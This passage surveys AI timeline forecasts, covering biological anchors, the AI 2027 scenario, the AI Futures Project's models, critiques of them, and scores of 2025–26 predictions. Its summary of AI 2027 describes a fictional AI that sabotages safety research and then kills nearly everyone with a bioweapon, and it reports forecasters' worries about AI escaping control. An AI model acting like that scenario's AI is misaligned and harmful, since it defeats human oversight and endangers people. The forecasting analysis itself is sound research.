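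Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux". In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. A reader noticed that these figures oddly imply that the chance of arrival averages 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 but only 1 point a year in the following decade.

### Whether brains say anything about dates

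Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that comparing AI's computation with the brain's gives no information about when AI will arrive. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will match people once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy in different ways, and he thought the same was true of computation. AI might need far less computation than the comparison suggests if researchers find a much better design, but a brain's worth won't be enough if they lack an essential idea.

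Earlier forecasts support his doubts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. Supercomputers reached his estimate on time but were still far less capable than people.

Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it useful. He argues in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that it narrows the range of plausible dates without identifying a single one. His strongest example is the evolution anchor. If developers could repeat all the computation that evolution used, they should be able to rediscover whatever makes human brains special, and they could probably do it with much less. Even if they needed the full amount, Cotra's figures implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

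Exponential trends also help him, because they turn huge errors in the requirement into modest errors in the date. In the example above, a requirement 100 times as large delays the crossing by only about five years. One that is 10 million times as large delays it by about 17, if prices and budgets keep following the same trends. A forecaster who knows almost nothing about how much computation AI needs can therefore still say something about which decade the crossing will fall in.

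This reply works only if more computation, together with steady improvements in algorithms, is enough. Yudkowsky disputes that assumption when he argues that ideas are missing, and no calculation within the model can answer him. His point about better designs is less damaging to Karnofsky, who could accept that the anchors mostly show how late AI might arrive. But then the median of 2050, the number most people remembered, deserves little weight.

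The engineer who graded the futurists noted that the forecast chance of transformative AI by 2100 varied between 34% and 88% depending on how much cheaper computation became after 2025. Cotra's main estimate was that it would become a million times cheaper, and he saw no good evidence for that figure from anyone who knew the semiconductor industry well. He thought hundreds of pages of modelling had made a guess look more reliable than it was, as Kurzweil's graphs had done.

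Another forecaster recalled putting his own preferred values into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. The spreadsheet let two people who disagreed by 20 years see which inputs they disagreed about, something Erdil and Barnett needed a long conversation to do, though critics can take his result as proof that the model returns whatever its user already believes. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky called the method the best available for estimating the date, while admitting that it had little of the history or expert scrutiny that climate models have.

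### The forecast in late 2026

AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so nobody can score Cotra's forecast. Her assumptions have mostly held up better than the date she predicted. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits her with foreseeing the current boom and that AI would keep improving as developers used more computation. She turned out to be right in most cases where people challenged her assumptions at the time. But the paper concludes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and that serious estimates now run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Even Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040.

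Cotra's assumption about how fast algorithms improve now looks like the weakest of her inputs. Researchers had already found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition program from 2012, was halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, and for the lifetime anchor she allowed only a hundredfold improvement by 2100. In the simplified example, shortening the halving time from two years to 16 months moves the crossing from 2041 to 2039, and shortening it to six months moves the crossing to 2033. Cotra's 2022 revision listed about five reasons for shorter timelines, and none was simply faster progress in algorithms.

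Yudkowsky was therefore only partly right. Nobody should have relied on the 2050 median, but a large part of the error seems to have come from underestimating an ordinary trend, not from the comparison with brains. Someone who had kept Cotra's anchors but assumed faster trends would have come much closer to today's forecasts.

Her report improved on *The Year 2000* by giving probabilities for particular years. The 2020 model gave about a 5% chance that a developer could afford transformative AI by 2028, and 9–11% by 2031 or 2032. If that happens by 2028, the outcome will favor a forecaster who gave it 25% over Cotra's model by a likelihood ratio of 5. Cotra's own more recent probabilities for those years are also about five times the model's, though for a less demanding milestone. People may still disagree about whether the event has happened, because "as large as the Industrial Revolution"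 is almost as hard to check as "reliable weather forecasts", and a developer might be able to afford such an AI without having built one.

Some later forecasters still estimated how much computation a given ability requires, but no longer based the estimate on the brain. The AI Futures Project, for example, uses METR's time horizons instead.

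## AI 2027 and the models behind its dates

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published on 3 April 2025 that describes month by month how AI might surpass people at every mental task by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, led the work. He worked on the whole story with Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

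In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that program well enough to speed up its own research. By early 2026, the company's software progress is 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone. In early 2027, when the agents can do nearly all of the company's coding, China steals its best model. The AIs go on to build better AIs, and superintelligence arrives about a year after automated coding. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the committee votes to keep racing, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other it votes to slow down, and the company switches to a safer design that stays under human control.

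### What the authors had to decide

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said he and his coauthors wrote AI 2027 as a story because many people had argued that AI could take over, but hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like. Someone who writes a month-by-month account has to say who would notice AI escaping control and what they would do about it, details that a general warning can leave out. Readers can then point to the month in which they stop believing the account.

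The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 role-playing exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They had to choose a particular goal for the AI, although Lifland recalled giving their choice only a 10% or 20% chance of being right. They tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months, but couldn't find one whose international politics they believed. Their hopeful ending therefore works only if the safety problem is fairly easy.

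Detail also makes a forecast less likely to come true. If a story has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 11%. But choosing the most likely event every month would be misleading too. In Lifland's hypothetical example, something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the more likely outcome would never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one over three years is 67%. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few such events.

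The title misled some readers about the date. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2027 when the team started writing but 2028 by the time they published, and changing the story would have taken a lot of work. Lifland's median was about 2031. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their mode, or most likely year. A mode can come well before a median when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%.

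### From a time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, published alongside the story, estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI company's programming tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. In December 2025, the project's *AI Futures Model* introduced a more intuitive target, the "Automated Coder". An AI company with one would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on coding because they expect AI that automates AI research to speed up everything that follows.

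Like Cotra's biological anchors, the model estimates how much effective compute the target requires and when a developer will have that much, but it bases the requirement on METR's time horizons instead of the brain. The forecaster first guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. The model then calculates how much more effective compute is needed to reach that horizon from today's, and projects effective compute forward. Lifland said on AXRP that he avoids extrapolating by calendar date because the trend should slow when investment and hiring can't keep growing at their present rates, and help from AI should speed it up.

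A simplified example, which leaves out those two effects and is not the AI Futures Project's own calculation, shows how much the inputs matter. Suppose today's best AI has an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours, and an Automated Coder needs one of a work-year, or 2,000 hours. That is 1,333 times as long, or 10.4 doublings. The table shows how many months this would take, along with the results for two more demanding targets:

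| Time per doubling | One work-year | Three work-years | 100 work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 57 | 66 | 94 |
| 4 months | 42 | 48 | 68 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% less each time | 27 | 29 | 33 |

If two people's estimates of the doubling time differ by only a month and a half, their predicted dates will differ by 15 months. If one also expects each doubling to be slightly shorter than the last, the gap will be two and a half years. No measurement available today can show who is right about doublings that haven't happened yet.

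Lifland gives two reasons to expect the doublings to get shorter. If AI eventually does better than people on tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. He also thinks an AI needs to learn many new skills to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, but few to go from tasks that take a person 100 years to tasks that take 500. In 2025 he gave steady doubling and shortening doublings a 45% chance each, and he now gives shortening doublings 90%.

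The first reason seems sound but doesn't help much with predicting dates, because the doubling times could start to shorten in 2027 or in 2050. Lifland admits that the shape of the curve is very hard to set. He chose it by estimating how difficult various jumps would be, before checking what dates his estimates implied. He also expects AI's success rate to fall less steeply with task length as AI gets better at long tasks, but he said this did not seem to be happening yet.

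### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the original model. One objection was that the shortening doublings almost determined the answer by themselves, so the forecast hardly depended on how good AI is today. In the example above, doublings that start at 4 months and shrink by 10% each time never take more than 40 months in total, however many there are. An AI that starts with a time horizon of 1.5 seconds instead of 1.5 hours would reach a work-year less than ten months later. With steady doublings, the same change would delay it by almost four years.

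titotal also found that the assumed curve fitted the record of past time horizons poorly, and argued that an elaborate simulation had made guesses look like research. Critics had made the same complaint about Cotra's report, and the same defence applies. titotal could find the assumption that mattered most because the model was explicit, which nobody could have done with Kokotajlo's intuition that AI was a few years away.

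The AI Futures Project later also found that its original model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and the computing power that experiments need, and that a bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. With Lifland's median inputs and shortening doublings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. About two of the five years' difference came from expecting less help from early AI, and about one each came from including experiments in the model, expecting slower growth in computing power and staff, and revising estimates of the other inputs. Better modelling had changed the forecasters' views more than anything that had happened in AI since April.

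The new model still relies heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. Kokotajlo reported that changing only this assumption, so that every doubling takes the same time, delayed his date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. So titotal's main objection also applies to the new model, although people can now see how much the assumption affects the forecast and change it themselves.

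### AI that speeds up AI research

After the Automated Coder, the next milestone in the model is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which also matches the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the authors call research taste. Whether progress then accelerates depends on two opposing effects. AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment, but every discovery makes the next one harder to find. In the model's equation, *S* is the efficiency of AI software:

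*growth rate of S = research effort / S^β*

Research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments, and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency, *S*, halves the growth that the same effort produces. Growth speeds up only if better software makes research effort grow faster than *S^β*.

One ratio summarises the outcome. It divides the time AI's speed-up of software research takes to double by the time the previous doubling took. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With a ratio of 0.7, the figure in the AI 2027 model, ten doublings would take 19 months. With 1.2, the median in the new model, they would take 13 years. These figures count only improvements in taste, so growth in computing power would shorten both times. The ratio is below 1 in 38% of the new model's simulations and no higher than 0.7 in 17%.

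This puts numbers on Yudkowsky's analogy to a nuclear chain reaction. He and Christiano could each express their view as a different value of the ratio, but there is little data to decide between them. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he didn't much trust the model's forecast of when automated coding would arrive, and trusted its forecast of what would follow even less.

### April and August 2026

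Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI had moved later twice during 2025, from 2027 to 2028 and then to about the end of 2029. In 2026 he and Lifland revised their forecasts three times, each time towards an earlier date. Their medians for the Automated Coder, and those of their colleague Brendan Halstead, were:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
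| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. METR had released a new version of its time horizons with a faster trend, and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. In the simplified example, Kokotajlo's two changes reduce the wait from 66 months to 42.

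The change in the required time horizon shows how little the data constrained it. A new model can show that AI has progressed, but one person's impression of it is weak evidence about how much more progress is needed. In December Kokotajlo had wondered whether a time horizon of one month would be enough or whether 100 years would be needed, a 1,200-fold difference, or about ten doublings.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, switched to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, as their favourite measure. They assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

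The advantage is that people disagree much less about the target. In the full model, the uplift from an Automated Coder is 32 instead of 20, and using 32 delays the date by less than four months. Whether growth is exactly exponential also matters less, because only about four doublings remain.

The disadvantage is that nobody can measure uplift well. The same calculation gives 2030 if the true figure in August was 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lower bound, and September 2027 if it was 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Kokotajlo based the doubling time partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. He argued that exaggeration would affect the growth rate only if it increased over time. But staff might well exaggerate more as enthusiasm about AI rises, and METR's first trial showed that programmers can be wrong even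 about whether AI is helping them.

The authors' third method was to extrapolate AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, so the agreement may partly reflect his own expectations. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits in a footnote that the authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

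The August forecasts also show how much colleagues who share a model and its data can still disagree. Kokotajlo and Lifland both gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by the first half of 2027, but Kokotajlo's 90% date was April 2030 and Lifland's was October 2070. They disagreed more about how far to trust their shared model than about AI. Lifland put his dates later than the model's partly because it might contain mistakes nobody had found, and because AI might run short of useful training data. He had made a similar allowance in 2025 and thought events had justified it. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's dates.

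From August, the authors also made their forecasts conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible. This makes their reasoning clearer but the forecasts harder to score, because if governments or companies slow AI down, a late arrival won't show that they were wrong.

### November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared three months later, and Lifland and colleagues used it to derive their 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the authors, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%. All the authors now expected one in 2027.

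They compared several ways of estimating when it would arrive:

| Method | Arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
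| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method is a brute-force form of Bayesian updating. The authors run the model many times with different inputs and discard every run in which AI has not sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November 2026. With Kokotajlo's inputs, they discard at least 24 of every 25 runs. The remaining runs come from the edge of what he had thought plausible, where his estimates are least reliable. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later.

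When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model's structure may also be wrong, and choosing among its simulations won't fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. In December 2025 they had lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. METR's figure suggests that the true effect was larger than the corrected model predicted, and about five months ahead of the original story. The old model did have a bug, but correcting it moved the forecast further from what METR found.

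Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence is only about automating AI research. In the model, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is one more milestone on the path that runs through automated AI research. People with long timelines usually dispute that step because they think AI would still lack data from other fields. METR's report doesn't address this, so it gives them no reason to change their minds about superintelligence. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. That would weaken the feedback loop, since AI can't produce chips as quickly as it produces code.

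Others accepted the direction of the revision but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move an arrival date a great deal. Naam thinks the forecasts are wrong about the present as well. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario were 111 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 114 times Google's.

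### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out a broader alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, whose effects were enormous but took decades. They argue that inventing better AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products are separate processes, each with its own speed limit. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

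Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Benchmarks reveal little about such failures, because they measure what AI can do in a test, not whether an organisation can depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people, especially people using AI, at tasks such as persuasion or forecasting world events. They expect many jobs to turn into supervising AI.

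Their argument about adoption is strong for hospitals and factories but weaker for AI research. An AI company can start using a new model on the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers or regulators, and the feedback loop in AI 2027 happens almost entirely inside one company. A defender of the normal-technology view therefore has to argue that research has its own bottlenecks. Slow experiments and the lack of data from the outside world are the obvious candidates, and Tadepalli mentions both.

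Later in 2025 the two groups jointly published a statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", roughly AI that can do whatever people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. They expected AI to beat most existing benchmarks soon but thought it might still fail at mundane tasks. They thought strong AGI might not arrive this decade, but expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet even without it.

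Both groups also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should be open to audits. They supported the spread of AI through the economy and wanted governments to be able to detect a secret intelligence explosion, which both thought would be bad.

The statement suggests that the two groups differ mainly over whether and when strong AGI will arrive. Karger and colleagues found the opposite among economists, who disagreed mostly about the effects of a given level of AI. The two results are compatible, because strong AGI is far more capable than the AI in the economists' scenarios, and much of the dispute about effects may disappear once people imagine an AI that can do everything. But people writing a joint statement choose sentences they can all sign, and "would not be a normal technology" leaves room to disagree about what would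 happen.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

On 27 November 2026 Patel released the discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Patel had planned a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at about 20%.

Erdil traced the difference to the idea of a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself so efficiently that it makes something like ten years of progress in six months with a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil did not think the evidence justified much confidence in this. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and expected AI's remaining weaknesses, such as how much data it needs to learn, to disappear soon afterwards. They therefore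 disagreed about a quantity that the AI Futures Model expresses as the ratio between successive doublings, and neither had direct evidence for it.

Both men thought that even a 20% chance called for a serious plan for how AI might transform the world, and that nobody had one. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a treaty. These steps require fairly little sacrifice, so they make sense at either probability.

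A pause in AI development would mean giving up much more, and Erdil thought it was too early for one. Kokotajlo believed that unless AI companies slowed down substantially, people would probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years. If a pause were justified only when the chance of an explosion exceeded, say, 30%, they would reach opposite decisions based on their probabilities. They also disagreed about how well powerful AIs would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

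They ended with predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence. Erdil expected AI that could beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that could do simple chores such as folding laundry at about human speed. In March 2025, Erdil had said that success at unfamiliar Pokémon games would shorten his timelines. Since he now expects AI to master games within a year, that success should hardly change his mind.

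The question about 2029 would be more informative. If we take Kokotajlo's probability as 50%, an intelligence explosion before then would favour him by 2.5 to 1, and its absence would favour Erdil by 1.6 to 1. The outcome would provide about 0.3 bits of evidence on average, about six times what Yudkowsky and Christiano could expect from their Olympiad bet.

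## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 scored against what happened

Nobody can score Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions yet, but many 2025 forecasts about the next year or two already have answers. The largest collection comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

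LEAP's panellists receive a new survey roughly every month and explain their answers in writing. For most quantities they give a median and the values they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. Most surveys of AI researchers use a new sample each time, so a change in the average could come from a change in who answered. LEAP's organisers can ask the same people a question again and see whose forecasts have changed.

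In the first three surveys, disagreement between experts made up 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up 49%. Profession explained little of the disagreement. Economists, computer scientists, policy specialists and people in industry gave similar forecasts as groups, but individuals within each group differed widely.

### A vote share reported as a probability

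One of LEAP's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030, in scenarios much like those Karger and colleagues later gave economists. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. In November 2025 readers noticed that the organisers had instead asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match at the end of 2030.

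Readers can't work out how likely an expert thinks rapid progress is from the vote share she forecasts. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel would recognise it if it came, and 15% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. She should then forecast a vote share of 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%. A second expert might forecast 23% because he is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of his colleagues to choose "rapid" by mistake. The two forecasts are almost the same, even though only the first expert thinks rapid progress is possible. At least one superforecaster also admitted misreading the question and giving his own probability, so the 23% is probably an average of answers to different questions.

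The organisers asked experts to forecast a vote because votes can be counted, and the forecasts scored, even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Reciprocal scoring in the 2022 tournament relied on other people's opinions for the same reason. A critic suggested asking each expert for both their own probability and a forecast of the vote. The institute corrected its description of the result within weeks and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The mistake affected one of the 18 questions and none of the scores below.

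### Mostly too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared LEAP's forecasts, including his own as a panellist, with events up to October 2026. Epoch AI reviewed an earlier survey by AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast AI's progress in 2025. Most had worked in AI for five years or less, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better than people by 2030.

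In the table, FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of faults in real software. Revenue is annualised, meaning what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Measure and date | Forecasters | Typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
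| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | LEAP experts | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
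| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most LEAP panellists | 4% | 5.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters missed most clearly on FrontierMath. Only 23% of LEAP's experts had a median forecast of 90% or more by the end of 2030, and AI reached that score four years before then. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted only 32% for the end of 2026, less than AI Digest's respondents had predicted for the end of 2025. He says he erred partly because AI had been improving faster since 2024 and he had forecast a pace between the new trend and the old one. He also says he misjudged how scores rise on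 a hard test. Going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going later from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees the first step and expects another two points will forecast far too low.

The experts' miss on LiveCodeBench Pro is less striking when counted in problems than in percentages. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. The experts' forecast of 14% was therefore about two problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd reports a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight. The two scores may come from different versions of the test, since its makers keep changing the problems, but both are well above the forecast.

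LEAP's experts forecast METR's time horizon in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The best published figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but before it closed METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The public models METR tested in November had time horizons of up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate. If their success rate falls with task length as in the earlier example, their 80% time horizon is nearly 7 hours, twice what the experts expected.

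Some of the other errors came partly from bad starting figures. LEAP's organisers told panellists that AI assisted 2% of US work hours in November 2024, but a later version of the same study gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. A panellist who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 was therefore expecting the share to double, whereas a rise from 4.1% to 5.7% is an increase of only about 40%. Panellists may therefore have overestimated how fast the share would grow, even though their forecasts of its level were too low.

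AI Digest's respondents also had an outdated revenue figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. This explains only part of their underestimate. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the $30.4 billion the companies reached.

### Forecasts that were right or too high

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and he counts that forecast as correct. The US economy did grow at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of spending on AI, according to Axios in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). But building data centres adds to GDP even if AI makes no one more productive. Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November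 2026), and that growth rate is at the low end of the range for the previous two years.

AI Digest's respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Several had argued that companies were training their models specifically to do well on it. They also overestimated public concern by a factor of about three, perhaps because people who think about AI all day assume that others do too. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. That will probably be too high, since OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion in late November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026).

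*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, though not on revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that, across all the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July.

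These scores don't show whose timelines to trust. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's members came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, so very short timelines are compatible with good forecasts a year ahead, but long timelines are too. Epoch AI points out that Erdil and Lifland differed less about how fast test scores would rise than about what high scores would mean. If someone expects AI to master every test and still be unable to do most jobs, high test scores don't contradict that forecast.

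Likewise, the general finding that forecasters predicted slower progress than occurred is good evidence that they should raise their estimates of AI's benchmark scores for next year, but weaker evidence about the economy, where the cautious forecasts have mostly been right.

### The mathematics surprise

Nearly everyone's forecasts about mathematics were wrong by decades. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven problems in 2000 as the most important in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

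OpenAI announced a solution to another, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

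The survey's wording can't explain all of the 28-year error. In 2023, researchers' answers about human-level AI shifted by 17 years when the question took a different form. Even if the form of the mathematics question had made that forecast 17 years too late, the corrected date would be 2037, still 11 years after the event.

A median of 2054 still allows some chance of 2026. If the yearly chance is constant, a 50% chance over 30 years is about 2.3% a year, or between 4% and 5% by the end of 2026. One event that unlikely would be a poor reason to distrust a forecaster, but this one came with the other errors about mathematics and programming, all in the same direction. By October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems.

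LEAP's experts did better than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them said more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%, so the proof favours the first group over the second by at least 2.7 to 1. Many optimists had cited AI's results at the Mathematical Olympiad and a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Sceptics either ignored the remark or dismissed it as publicity. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

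Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between problems with known answers, like FrontierMath's, and problems that need a new idea. That was a reasonable belief in 2025, and many mathematicians shared it. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who expected what happened. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

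The Riemann proof would probably also have won Yudkowsky a bet that he and Christiano considered in 2021 but never made, on whether an automated proof would come before very rapid economic growth. They might have disputed whether the proof counted as "automated", because Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the way.

### What company leaders predicted

Leaders of AI companies have made much bolder predictions than LEAP's experts. Those in the table either gave a date or came close to giving one:

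| Leader and date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), December 2024 | AI increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), for 2025 | AI agents join the workforce | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), for 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Missed |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | DeepMind and mathematicians solve a Millennium Prize Problem within about 18 months | OpenAI announced a solution after 20 months |
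| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AGI probably developed during Donald Trump's second term | Open until January 2029 |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | Open until 2030 |

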